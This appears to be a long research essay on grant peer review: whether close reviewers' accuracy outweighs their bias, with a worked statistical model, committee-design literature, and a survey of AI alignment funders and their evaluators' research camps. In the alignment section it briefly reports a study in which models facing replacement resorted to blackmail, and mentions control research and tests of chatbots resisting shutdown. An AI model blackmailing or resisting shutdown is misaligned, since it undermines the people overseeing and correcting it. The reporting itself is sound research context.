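The language models' results show how little agreement with experts can prove. The best model had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 between human reviewers, although it had read only two sections of each application. Thelwall and colleagues present this as agreement with experts, since they have nothing better to compare the model with. The correlation shows that the model can partly predict what reviewers will approve of, but not whether it can recognise good research.

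The strength of the evidence that close reviewers are more accurate therefore depends on what they are predicting. The evidence is fairly good for citations, because it comes from two funders and two quite different measures of closeness, but it is much weaker for the worth of the research.

### Outcomes that would separate insight from shared taste

To separate the two, researchers would need outcomes that don't depend on the approval of the reviewer's own field.

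One such outcome is whether the work replicates, meaning that another laboratory, ideally one with no stake in the approach, repeats it and gets the same result. If close reviewers have real insight, the projects they rate highly should replicate more often than those distant reviewers rate highly. If they only share their field's taste, the projects they favour should be cited more but replicate no more often. Replication shows whether a finding is true but not whether it matters, so a reviewer could do well on this test by preferring safe, dull projects.

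Adoption outside the area is better evidence that work matters than adoption within it. A regulator might lower the legal limit for a pesticide because of a study, or kidney researchers might take up a method that neurotoxicologists developed. Researchers could test for this roughly in data like Li's or the Novo Nordisk Foundation's by counting only citations from outside the reviewer's area. If close reviewers' advantage disappeared, shared taste would be the likely explanation. Insight would be the more likely explanation if the advantage remained, though outsiders often rely on a field's own opinion of its best work.

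The cleanest evidence would come from tests fixed in advance. Before the funder decides, an applicant could commit to a result that anyone can check, such as correctly identifying at least 15 of 20 nerve poisons in unlabelled samples. Each reviewer would then state the probability of success, and the funder would later calculate:

error = (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure

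A neurotoxicologist who gives a project an 80% chance of success has a squared error of 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. A cardiologist who says 50% because he has no idea has an error of 0.25 either way. Over many projects, the neurotoxicologist will have the lower average error only if she can tell which ones will succeed. The weak point is the choice of test, because if neurotoxicologists write all the tests, they may choose ones that their favourite methods pass easily, and their taste will affect the results again.

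All these outcomes exist only for funded projects. Thelwall and colleagues mention that some funders choose by lottery among proposals that pass a quality threshold. If those funders kept each reviewer's score, researchers could compare the results of high- and low-scoring projects without the correction that Franzoni and colleagues needed, at least for proposals that entered the lottery.

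## How much bias cancels the gain in accuracy

If close reviewers judge proposals more accurately, a funder still needs to know how much bias would make them choose worse than neutral but less accurate reviewers. The illustrative calculation below, which uses invented numbers, shows that the answer depends heavily on how many reviewers there are and whether they are biased in the same direction.

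### One reviewer and two proposals

A funder has money for one of two pesticide proposals. Proposal A comes from the camp that thinks nerve damage starts in the cell's energy supply, and proposal B comes from the camp that blames the immune system. The quality of each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so choosing by coin toss would give an average quality of 0.

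Let D be A's quality minus B's. The two qualities vary independently, so their variances add and D has a variance of 2. The reviewer sees D plus a random error with variance T. She then adds a bias, b, towards A and picks A if the total is above zero. We can work out in four steps how good her pick will be.

1. A funder that always chose B would get 0 on average, and choosing A instead changes the result by D. The expected quality of the pick is therefore the average of D, with every case in which she picks B counted as zero.
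2. Let Y be what she sees before she adds her bias. Its variance is 2 + T, which we can call S². Only 2 parts of that variance come from real differences in quality, so the best estimate of D is Y × 2/S².
3. She picks A when Y is above −b. The average of Y, with all other cases counted as zero, is S × φ(b/S). Here φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve: φ(x) = 0.399 × e^(−x²/2).
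4. Multiplying this by the 2/S² from step 2 gives the result:

expected quality of the pick = (2/S) × φ(b/S)

Suppose the close reviewer is a neurotoxicologist from camp A with T = 2.5, so her S is about 2.12. The distant reviewer is a cardiologist with T = 4 and no bias, so his S is about 2.45. His picks are worth 0.326 on average, and hers are worth 0.376 if she has no bias. The picks of a reviewer who saw quality exactly would be worth 0.564.

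| Close reviewer's bias towards A | Expected quality of her pick | How often A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.376 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.337 | 68% |
| 1.14 | 0.326 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.293 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 83% |

A small bias does very little harm, because it changes the reviewer's choice only when the two proposals look almost equally good to her. The harm grows quickly as the bias increases, and a bias of 1 does about four times as much as a bias of 0.5.

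To find the break-even point, we set her formula equal to the cardiologist's and solve for b:

break-even b = S(close) × √(2 ln(S(distant)/S(close))) = 2.12 × √(2 × 0.144) ≈ 1.14

The neurotoxicologist therefore picks better research than the cardiologist until her bias slightly exceeds 1, the standard deviation of quality. At that point the funder gets equally good research from either reviewer, but Camp A wins 70% of the time with the neurotoxicologist and 50% with the cardiologist, even though the camps' proposals are equally good on average.

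It is hard to say whether real reviewers' bias is below 1.14. Li estimated that the bias from one more close permanent member at NIH equalled about a quarter of a standard deviation of quality. But that was the effect on a whole committee's decision, and the member's own bias may have been several times larger.

Li's model also has a level of bias above which a committee should ignore its reviewer. This calculation has no such level, because the money must go to one of two proposals with the same expected quality, and even a very biased reviewer chooses between them better than a coin toss would.

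### A rival costs as much as a friend

The formula uses only the square of b, so a bias of −1 lowers the value of a reviewer's picks as much as a bias of +1. If the neurotoxicologist dislikes camp A and takes a point off its proposal, her picks are worth 0.337, the same as when she adds a point, but A wins 32% of the time instead of 68%. A funder that wants the best research therefore has as much reason to exclude admirers as equally biased rivals, although the ERC's rules mention only rivalry.

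Harshness towards pesticide proposals in general would not affect this choice, because it would lower A and B equally.

### Why a larger panel tolerates less bias

If the funder averages the scores of n reviewers of the same kind, and their errors are independent, the noise falls from T to T/n. If the close reviewers all come from camp A and share the same bias, the bias b does not change.

| Reviewers on the panel | Close reviewers with no bias | Distant reviewers | Break-even bias |
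|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.376 | 0.326 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.399 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.492 | 0.461 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.532 | 0.515 | 0.38 |

With four reviewers instead of one, it takes only about half as much bias to cancel the neurotoxicologists' advantage in accuracy, because averaging removes most of the cardiologists' noise but none of the neurotoxicologists' shared bias. With a bias of 1, one neurotoxicologist chooses better than one cardiologist (0.337 against 0.326), but four neurotoxicologists choose clearly worse than four cardiologists (0.407 against 0.461). A funder might reasonably use a close reviewer when it can get only one opinion, but refuse to fill a panel with close reviewers.

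Funders may not notice that a panel leans one way. *Is the panel fair?* (2024), a study of panels in Italy's research assessments, argues that a panel balanced by gender, age, affiliation and field can still be unbalanced in its scholarly thinking. It also warns that whoever appoints a panel could use this to settle the outcome in advance.

### One reviewer from each camp

The funder could instead pair a neurotoxicologist from camp A with one from camp B. If one has a bias of +1 and the other −1, their average has no bias, and the noise falls to 1.25. The pair's picks are worth 0.443, compared with 0.399 for two cardiologists and 0.379 for two neurotoxicologists from camp A.

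The biases do not have to cancel exactly. If they are +1.5 and −0.5, the average still favours A by 0.5, but the pair is worth 0.426. The pair is still better than two cardiologists as long as the average bias is below 0.82.

If camp B has no available reviewer, the funder can pair the neurotoxicologist from camp A with a cardiologist. Averaging their scores halves the effect of her bias. At a bias of 1, this mixed pair is worth 0.405, slightly more than two cardiologists, and it keeps that advantage until her bias reaches about 1.2.

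The opposed pair works only if the funder averages their scores. If each reviewer instead votes for A or B, and the funder tosses a coin when they disagree, the result is the same as following one of them at random, so the pair is worth 0.337, no more than either reviewer alone. A vote doesn't show how much a reviewer preferred her own camp's proposal, and the biases can't cancel without that information.

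### What the result depends on

The break-even bias depends on how noisy each reviewer is, which a funder rarely knows. If the neurotoxicologist were only slightly more accurate than the cardiologist, with T = 3.5 instead of 2.5, the break-even bias would fall from 1.14 to 0.69.

Real reviewers may also be noisier than those in the example. Two cardiologists' scores in the example would have a correlation of 0.33, whereas Guthrie and colleagues reported agreement of about 0.2 in several studies. If all disagreement were noise, 0.2 would imply a T of 8. Doubling the noise for both kinds of reviewer raises the break-even for a single reviewer to 1.58. But some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in taste, which may include the bias we are trying to measure.

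Another assumption is that the camps' proposals are equally good on average. Suppose camp A's are half a point better. A noisy reviewer who can't separate two proposals should then lean towards A, and the ideal lean for the neurotoxicologist is T/2 times the half point, or about 0.6. That same lean would only do harm if the camps were equal. A rival's bias would also do more harm than a friend's when A is better. The camps disagree about which of them does better work, so a funder may be unable to tell whether a reviewer is biased or right.

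The panel results also assume that reviewers' errors are independent. Neurotoxicologists from one school of thought may all miss the same flaw or overrate the same technique. If half of the variance in their noise is shared, a close panel of four neurotoxicologists is worth 0.423 even without bias, less than the 0.461 for four cardiologists with independent errors.

Distant reviewers can share errors too. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's account of research funding, argues that strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave specialised proposals with reviewers from outside the domain. Such reviewers rely more on signals such as polished writing, prestigious partners and wording that closely matches the call. Every cardiologist on the panel can see these signals, so the same well-presented proposal may mislead all of them. If half of their noise is also shared,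 four cardiologists are worth 0.376, the same as a single unbiased neurotoxicologist. The close panel is then ahead again, with a break-even bias of 0.91.

### Experts who give their own specialty too much weight

Economists have studied a different kind of bias, in which each committee member judges one part of a project and cares too much about it. In *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee* (2020), Name Correa and Yildirim consider a planner who appoints specialists to vote on an interdisciplinary project. For a large pesticide project, a toxicologist might judge the laboratory work and an epidemiologist the survey of farm workers. The planner values all the parts equally and, unlike the experts, also counts the cost of changing the status quo.

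A specialist with this bias is too keen on a project when her part of it is good and too harsh when that part is bad, rather than simply generous to her field. The best amount of bias then depends on how many votes the project needs.

In their example, 11 experts vote, the quality of each part is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the status quo is worth 3/11. If approval requires five votes or fewer, the planner wants the least biased experts. If it requires six, bias makes no difference. If it requires seven to nine, the planner wants the most biased experts, and if it requires ten or eleven, moderately biased ones.

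This happens because an expert who cares about the other parts considers what a decisive vote would imply about the project. If approval takes three votes, hers is decisive only when eight others have voted no. That is evidence against the project, so she becomes stricter, as the planner wants. If approval takes eight votes, hers is decisive when seven others have voted yes, so she becomes more lenient, which the planner does not want. A fully biased expert ignores the others' findings and keeps her standard. But when approval has to be nearly unanimous, that standard lets one slightly weak part block a good project, so the planner wants experts with some bias, but not too much.

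Name Correa and Yildirim also find a reason to leave experts out. If all 11 experts are fully biased and the committee must be unanimous, the best committee has only seven or eight members, because each extra member is another possible veto. Under simple majority, the best committee includes all 11. The reason for exclusion is the veto rather than favouritism, so it doesn't apply when no single specialist can block a project.

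*Specialization and partisanship in committee search* (Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) studies specialists who see candidates one at a time and keep searching, at a cost, until they all accept one. The specialists do worse as their bias towards their own specialties grows. A specialist with sole power to decide still gains by giving a second specialist a veto, because what she learns is worth more than the control she gives up. This holds provided that the search cost is low enough and she cares at least a little about the other's subject.

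Moldovanu and Shi also compare specialists with generalists who can judge every attribute. Specialists reject some candidates who excel in only one respect and whom generalists would accept, but they accept some balanced candidates whom generalists would reject. In their example, specialists do better if judging two attributes takes a generalist twice as much effort as judging one takes a specialist. A distant reviewer on a grant panel is a poorer judge than these generalists, who judge each attribute as accurately as the specialists do.

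### Using what the funder knows about each reviewer

A funder that knew the neurotoxicologist's bias could subtract it and get her full accuracy without recruiting anyone else. *Designing Committees for Mitigating Biases* (Feldman, Mansour and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for votes, which carry less information than scores. In its model, experts and job candidates have known positions on a line, such as one running from experimental to theoretical research. Each expert sees every candidate's quality exactly, subtracts the candidate's distance from the expert's own position, and votes for the candidate with the highest result.

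Majority voting can fail to choose the best candidate here, however large the committee is. Suppose candidates at 0, 1/2 and 1 have qualities of 0, 1 and 1.4, and most experts are at or below 1/2. Those experts all prefer the middle candidate to the best one, because the extra distance of 0.5 outweighs the extra quality of 0.4. If most experts are on the other side, reversing the qualities produces the same failure.

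The planner can do better by considering who cast each vote. Suppose candidates A, B and C are at −1, 0 and 1, and two experts are at −0.4 and 0.4. The first expert votes for B, who is 0.2 closer to her than A is, so A can be at most 0.2 better than B. The second votes for C, who is 0.2 further from her than B is, so C must be at least 0.2 better than B. C is therefore at least as good as both A and B, despite getting only one of the two votes.

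Feldman and colleagues show that a planner can get as close to the best candidate as it likes by spacing enough experts evenly along the line. The number of experts needed grows with the number of candidates and doubles each time the planner halves the error it will accept. *Nearly Optimal Committee Selection For Bias Minimization* (Cai and Xue, 2023) extends this to research that differs in several ways. If it differs in two, halving the error takes four times as many experts. If a first round of voting shortens the list, the number of experts needed no longer depends on the number of candidates. But if experts list their top few candidates without ranking them, no committee is large enough to guarantee a good choice.

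These results support recruiting reviewers from across a field, but they assume that experts' judgments contain no noise and that the planner knows everyone's position. *Is the panel fair?* suggests that organisers can partly check the second assumption by mapping the social and intellectual connections between panel members. It considers formal quotas for schools of thought unworkable.

### Reviewers who choose what to reveal

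The calculation also assumes that each reviewer's score is their actual judgement plus a fixed bias. But the bias may grow if reviewers know the funder corrects for it, since a neurotoxicologist who expects the funder to subtract a point may add two points to the score.

In *A Model of Expertise* (1999), Krishna and Morgan examine advisers who know the truth exactly and choose their advice to get the decision they want. They find that consulting a second adviser never helps if both are biased in the same direction, and always helps if their biases are opposite. Opposed pairs also help in the calculation, but so does a second neurotoxicologist from camp A. She raises the value from 0.337 to 0.379 at a bias of 1 by averaging out some of the noise, which Krishna and Morgan's advisers don't have. They also find that two extremists are of no use, whereas in the calculation opposite biases cancel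 however large they are, so pairing the fiercest advocates of two camps is riskier than the calculation implies.

Pairs of reviewers with opposed biases can also do worse than like-minded pairs. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) assumes that experts can't lie but can pretend to know nothing. A neurotoxicologist could likewise stay silent about having heard that another laboratory tried the applicant's experiment and gave up.

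Suppose each of two experts has an independent 50% chance of knowing the relevant fact. If they want opposite decisions, one would reveal a favourable fact and the other an unfavourable one, so the funder hears the fact 50% of the time, whichever kind it is. If both want the proposal to succeed, the funder hears a favourable fact 75% of the time, because only one of them has to know it, but never hears an unfavourable one. The funder can still learn from their silence, since two supporters with nothing good to report probably know something bad.

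Bhattacharya and colleagues show that, under fairly standard assumptions, the like-minded pair is better when the experts' chances of being informed are independent, and the opposed pair is better when those chances are correlated enough, for example because both experts rely on the same data. Two supporters who always know the same things are no more informative than one. Reviewers from rival camps in one small field may well read the same papers and hear the same gossip, which would favour pairing them. The case for pairing them is weaker if they use different methods and sources.

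The funder also has to know which way each reviewer leans. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, considers experts who don't disclose whether their bias is moderate or extreme. A decision maker who is worried enough about extreme bias can do better with one expert than with two.

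## Who judges alignment proposals, and from which camps

Pairing reviewers from opposed camps works only if the funder knows what the camps are and who belongs to them. Nobody keeps a list of which AI alignment researchers belong to which camp, but researchers have described their aims publicly and several funders name their evaluators, so we can see roughly who judges whom.

### What each camp would count as progress

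One camp studies failures in existing models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes building "model organisms", controlled demonstrations of ways an AI system might go wrong. In one project, researchers put 16 leading models in simulated companies and let them send emails. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. This camp counts both reproducing a failure in the laboratory and tracing the computations behind it as progress.

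Control researchers assume that a model may already be trying to do harm. Their goal is to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when the systems attempt to, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* distinguishes from designing systems that never attempt them. A control researcher makes progress when a safeguard holds against a model that is trying to defeat it, whether or not anyone can explain the model's behaviour.

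Others want mathematical guarantees, including Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, computer scientists who advise the UK AI Security Institute on its alignment grants. Lincoln's reason is that a solution must withstand optimisation pressure, roughly a capable system's search for loopholes. A safeguard can pass many tests and still have a loophole, so this camp would count a proof as progress.

Researchers who work on corrigibility want an AI that willingly accepts correction. The Corrigibility Research Fund has one manager, an alignment researcher who calls himself Max. His *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026) describes corrigibility as a broad disposition that includes pointing out flaws and preferring straightforward plans. He does not consider a system corrigible if it obeys only because it has no choice. He thinks the subject needs philosophy to clarify the idea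 and mathematics to test people's intuitions about it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, hopes to avoid the problem by building systems with little tendency to act on their own. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Progress on this approach would mean building a useful system with no goals it might hide.

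Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe and that developers should stop trying to build one. They think progress now would mainly mean an international agreement to halt development.

One person can work in several of these camps, but reviewers from different camps can reach very different verdicts on the same proposal, even if they agree that the experiment would work. Suppose an applicant wants to test whether ten current chatbots resist being switched off. A researcher who builds model organisms might welcome the data, while a control researcher might ask whether a monitoring system would catch the resistance. Someone who wants guarantees would object that the results prove nothing about the next model. Max would probably turn it down, since he finds tests for incorrigible behaviour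 in current models easy and not very interesting.

### Who reads the proposals and who decides

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, relies mainly on its own staff to judge proposals. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. Staff investigate and recommend grants, and managers and other approvers sign off on them. One program officer, Jake Mendel, used to be a research scientist at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

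The team also partly decides which agendas get funded before anyone applies. In its call for technical safety proposals, Coefficient Giving put a star next to its favourite topics and a dagger next to those facing a high bar, and encouraged applicants who could choose between topics to avoid those with daggers. Even a neutral reviewer applying that list would fund some agendas more readily than others.

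Mentors at MATS, a research training programme, select the participants, so the close reviewer is also the future supervisor. Mendel, a grantmaker, is one of the mentors. MATS fellows who join his team help to lead grant investigations, so his choice of fellows can affect who later judges proposals.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, charities and AI companies. The institute describes two stages of review in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Experts called Research Sponsors first review short expressions of interest. They then help shortlisted applicants write full proposals, which a separate panel assesses before a Selection Board decides. The sponsors can't sit on that panel because the institute wants to avoid "advocacy bias". The rule is unusual because it deals with enthusiasm for a piece of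 research rather than a tie to a person.

The independent panel judges applications only after most have been rejected. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the first stage. Some of those applicants may have been ineligible, but the sponsors' view of what is worth doing probably affected many more people than the panel's did.

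An application must also meet all five of the institute's criteria, and a reviewer's camp can affect whether they think it does. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* requires a proposal to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to come from a capable team. The institute states no preference between theory and experiment, but a reviewer who doubts that philosophical work on corrigibility will ever affect a real system could fail it as not actionable. Each funder in the coalition may also score proposals by its own criteria. Applications have closed, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

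The Long-Term Future Fund chose close reviewers on principle. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million. It relied largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. EA Funds, which houses the fund, has listed managers from the AI evaluation organisation METR, Apollo Research and a Cambridge AI safety laboratory, though its list covers several funds. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's departing head argues that full-time grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply unless they have many years of earlier experience in it. Without that understanding, he thinks, they struggle to back promising ideas that others overlook or look down on.

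That fund is now closing, and its successor has a full-time head. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) introduces Lowe Lundin, who has run an impact consultancy and an AI grantmaking programme and has worked in venture capital. He knows the field as a funder, and his listed career includes no alignment research. EA Funds hopes that full-time staff will give applicants faster and more reliable answers.

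Other funders use outside experts in a more limited way. FAR.AI, a research organisation, says in *Grantmaking* that it considers only researchers whom experts nominate because it has too little capacity to evaluate open applications. At the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which helps to fund the Alignment Project, outside reviewers score specific parts of a proposal and the programme director weighs their scores (*Project review and selection process*, 2024).

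### Funding without a vote

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn, gives individual evaluators much more freedom than a panel that averages scores. These evaluators, called recommenders, specify for each application how valuable they think each additional dollar would be. The funder then chooses how much money to allocate through each recommender. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes plans for six recommenders and $10–20 million for the main track.

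Suppose five of six recommenders give a proposal 2 out of 10 and the sixth gives it 9. An ordinary panel would reject it because its average is about 3.2, but under this process the sixth recommender can still fund it from her share of the money. A hostile reviewer can therefore do little damage, while a friendly one can do a lot of good or harm. The process protects minority camps as long as they have a recommender on the panel and the funder gives that person enough money.

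Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, uses a version of the same process for many funders at once. Habryka (2026) expects its first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due around 23 October. He picks the evaluators, although funders can bring their own or choose projects themselves. Each evaluator receives 2% of the money given on her recommendation, or $40,000 on $2 million. She therefore earns more when more funders trust her, and it may be easiest to win the trust of those who already share her outlook.

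The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he reports that the latest round had more than 200 applications and that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on it, or less than nine minutes per application. He spent more time than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt he had too little, even though he already knew many of the applicants. A recommender with nine minutes per application has to rely heavily on what she already believes about a research agenda.

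Lightcone Commons tries to reduce this strain by letting evaluators skip applications. Zvi plans to skip anything outside his core interests by default. Evaluators will probably judge mostly work they already care about, so the platform selects for close reviewers without a rule requiring it.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* goes further than the government funders' lists in some respects. The organization asks grant investigators to disclose family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, past employers, and professional mentors and mentees. The remedy ranges from telling the other approvers to leaving the investigation, and depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Coefficient Giving also acknowledges that staff can get useful information from their connections to the field.

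The table compares the funders' published or reported rules.

| Funder | Who evaluates | Who decides | What the conflict rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its own grant staff | Managers and other approvers | Family, partners, close friends, money, past employers, mentors and mentees |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Part-time managers who mostly work in the field | The managers, subject to an internal review | Employment, board seats, money and close personal ties |
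| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Invited recommenders | The funder, who chooses whom to follow | Conflicts that recommenders declare and then vote on |
| Alignment Project | Research Sponsors, then a separate panel | A Selection Board | "Conflicts of interest", which its guidance to applicants does not define |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators chosen by Habryka or by a funder | Each funder | No rule in the launch announcement |

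None of these rules lists a shared research agenda. Coefficient Giving's policy ends with a general category for other interests, which could cover one.

The Long-Term Future Fund's draft rules were the most explicit about friendship. *Request for Feedback* proposed them in 2020 as a supplement to a general policy that covered a narrower set of conflicts, such as those involving a manager's current employer or one she had left within the past year. Under one version of the fund's rules, an evaluation by someone with a conflict was preferable to no evaluation or a significantly worse one. NIH makes a similar exception, but a fund whose managers work in a small field probably needs it more often.

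When the fund closed, it sent part of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, where its managers are among the evaluators. Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter replied that bias in where the money goes matters more than fees, and that in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. The commenter thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

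At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a recommender with a conflict of interest can answer questions about the applicant but must stay out of the discussion and can't fund the project. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* (2021), Zvi thought this mattered less than one might expect, because another recommender who likes the project can fund it instead. If that recommender belongs to the applicant's camp, the rule prevents favouritism based on the social tie but not favouritism towards the camp's research agenda.

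These ties are hard to avoid, as the Alignment Project shows. Bengio is one of its expert advisers, and he founded LawZero, one of its first 60 grantees. The advisers guide the programme's direction and research focus. The institute's description of their role does not include scoring proposals, so Bengio may have had no part in the decision to fund LawZero. The institute did not explain in its announcement how it had handled his two roles.

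### Counting the camps on two panels

If nearly every expert belongs to a camp, few named evaluators should be without one. The count below covers the Alignment Project's seven expert advisers and the eight evaluators Lightcone Commons has confirmed, one of whom joins in a later round. It classifies people by their jobs, public statements and best-known work. A full review of their publications might change some of these classifications.

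| | Alignment Project advisers | Lightcone Commons evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Clear camp | Lincoln and Goldwasser (guarantees), Buck Shlegeris (control), Bengio (systems that rarely act on their own) | Yudkowsky and Soares (halt) |
| Leaning towards a camp | None | Zvi and Habryka (towards MIRI's view) |
| No clear camp | Zico Kolter, Sydney Levine, Marcelo Mattar | Yafah Edelman, Katja Grace, Caleb Parikh, Elizabeth Van Nostrand |

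Only six of the 15 clearly belong to a camp, or eight if we include those who lean towards one. The claim is therefore wrong as a statement about everyone who evaluates or advises on alignment grants.

The people closest to the technical work mostly belong to a camp. Shlegeris, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Soares all founded or lead organisations that do, or once did, technical alignment research, and all four have a clear camp. The seven people without one include two cognitive scientists, two researchers who study AI trends and forecasts, a grantmaker and a writer. Most of them would not be close to the work in a proposal on, for example, the internal workings of a language model. The seventh, Kolter, heads a university machine learning department and takes no side between agendas in his statement for the project. His example suggests that a funder can find technically strong reviewers outside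 the camps, at least for work close to ordinary machine learning.

Fifteen people are too few for firm conclusions, and some classifications are debatable. For example, Mattar argues that cognitive science offers essential insights for alignment. This seems closer to ordinary loyalty to a discipline than to membership in a camp, since he doesn't say which alignment problem matters most, but one could classify it either way. The Alignment Project doesn't name the people who scored its proposals, so we may learn little about its reviewers by counting its advisers.

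Nobody on the Lightcone Commons list works mainly on control or on experiments with current models. Habryka is trying to change that and would like to recruit, among others, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Shlegeris leads, and Rohin Shah, who leads an alignment team at Google DeepMind. Neither had agreed to take part when Habryka published the list.

Membership can also change a good deal from year to year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main track had six recommenders in 2025. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names four of them, including MIRI's president, Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, so at least a third came from one organisation with an unusually definite view. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names three main-track recommenders, none of them from MIRI. An applicant whose approach MIRI's leaders consider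 hopeless may have had better prospects in 2024, although one sympathetic recommender could have been enough in either year.

Several evaluators also work for more than one funder. Soares and Zvi have served the Survival and Flourishing Fund and are evaluators for Lightcone Commons, to which Tallinn has conditionally promised $10 million. Habryka and Parikh link Lightcone Commons to the Long-Term Future Fund. An applicant turned down by all three funders has received fewer independent opinions than it appears, and any bias these evaluators share will affect the applicant's chances at each one.

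### Judging work whose premises the evaluator rejects

Max gives the most detailed account by a reviewer close to the applicants' work. He had $50,000 to $150,000 to give away and received more than 100 applications asking for over $2.4 million in total. He considers his expertise an advantage because most donors don't understand corrigibility, though he writes that nobody, including him, really understands it.

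He openly states which premises he rejects. Many applicants treated corrigibility as keeping a system under control, or as a narrow behaviour such as shutting down on request, and he lists both among the field's "most entrenched misunderstandings". He is also moderately averse to funding research that a company such as Anthropic would be eager to hire someone to do. A control researcher might consider some of the same proposals sound and useful. If so, the applicants' mistake was to apply to a fund with a different idea of the problem. Rejection on those grounds is hard to distinguish from bias when the evaluator's idea of the problem is itself in dispute.

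Max was suspicious of applicants who cited his work without seeming to understand it, though a less expert reader might have taken the citations as a sign of quality. He was most excited by applicants who did not resemble a large group of others, so he did not simply favour people who agreed with him. But several winners had sent him early ideas that he quietly turned down, and they returned with what he considered much better ones. His feedback probably improved their research somewhat and also taught them something about what he likes.

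To check his judgment, Max gave 93 of the applications to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, together with a draft of his own methods and views. They disagreed about whether an applicant was promising in 21% of cases, and after looking again, Max agreed with Claude in most of these. This is useful evidence that a single reader makes many careless errors. It can't show whether Max's views on corrigibility are right, because he had instructed Claude to apply them. He also points out that labelling every applicant "Not Promising" would have matched his judgments more often than Claude did.

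Zvi recognised a similar problem on his first panel in 2021. Most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He wrote that anyone who thought the outlook behind those choices was wrongheaded would object to both the process and the grants. Recommenders disagreed about individual projects, but that didn't help an applicant who rejected the outlook they shared.

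A recommender from the 2026 round argues in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the process is slow and bad for both applicants and recommenders. He still calls the resulting decisions "moderately good by my lights" and estimates that they probably achieve more than half the value a better system could with the same budget. The reliability of that estimate depends on his own judgment of which grants are good.

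### What applicants can find out

Applicants rarely learn enough to say that the wrong camp judged them. The Alignment Project gives unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, and Lightcone Commons by default shows evaluators' rankings only to funders and other evaluators. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, used the heading "SFF main round did us dirty!" for a funding appeal on Manifund, a website for charitable projects. The heading doesn't include a reason, and the group does advocacy rather than research, so its complaint is weak evidence of how SFF treats rival research agendas.

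None of the announcements, policies and reports described here gives each evaluator's scores for every proposal, including rejected ones, so they can't show whether evaluators favour their own camp. Max published only overall totals, and the Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports with aggregated figures and examples of what it funded.

Some funders do collect the data needed to test for camp bias. Every Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender sets values for individual applications, so an analyst with access to them could label recommenders and applications by camp and compare recommenders' ratings of the same application, as the ERC study did with nationality. Since each track has only a few recommenders a year, the analyst would have to combine several rounds. The test would be harder on Lightcone Commons, because evaluators can skip proposals they don't care about, and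 the missing ratings might be the ones that would have revealed a bias.

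## What excluding close evaluators would cost alignment

Without evaluators' individual scores, nobody can measure how much an exclusion rule would harm alignment, but an invented example can show what the rule would remove.

Suppose a funder can find 20 people qualified to judge technical alignment proposals, five from each of four camps, A to D. An applicant from camp A has worked with three of the 20, two in her own camp and one in camp B. The funder could bar her collaborators, everyone in camp A, or everyone who belongs to any camp.

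| Who the funder bars | Who is left | Left from camp A | Knowledge lost | Favour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her collaborators | 17 | 3 | What three people know from working with her | Favour from social ties |
| Everyone in camp A | 15, including the collaborator in camp B | 0 | Inside knowledge of the approach | Favour for the approach, and two of the three social ties |
| Everyone with a camp | None of the 20, so only generalists | 0 | Most experience of doing alignment research | Favour and hostility from all four camps |

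Barring collaborators is roughly what NIH does. The three remaining members of camp A can still judge whether the idea is new and whether the method works, though they may favour the idea because they believe in the approach. If the funder picks three evaluators at random, barring collaborators lowers the chance of getting at least one member of camp A from 60% to 46%.

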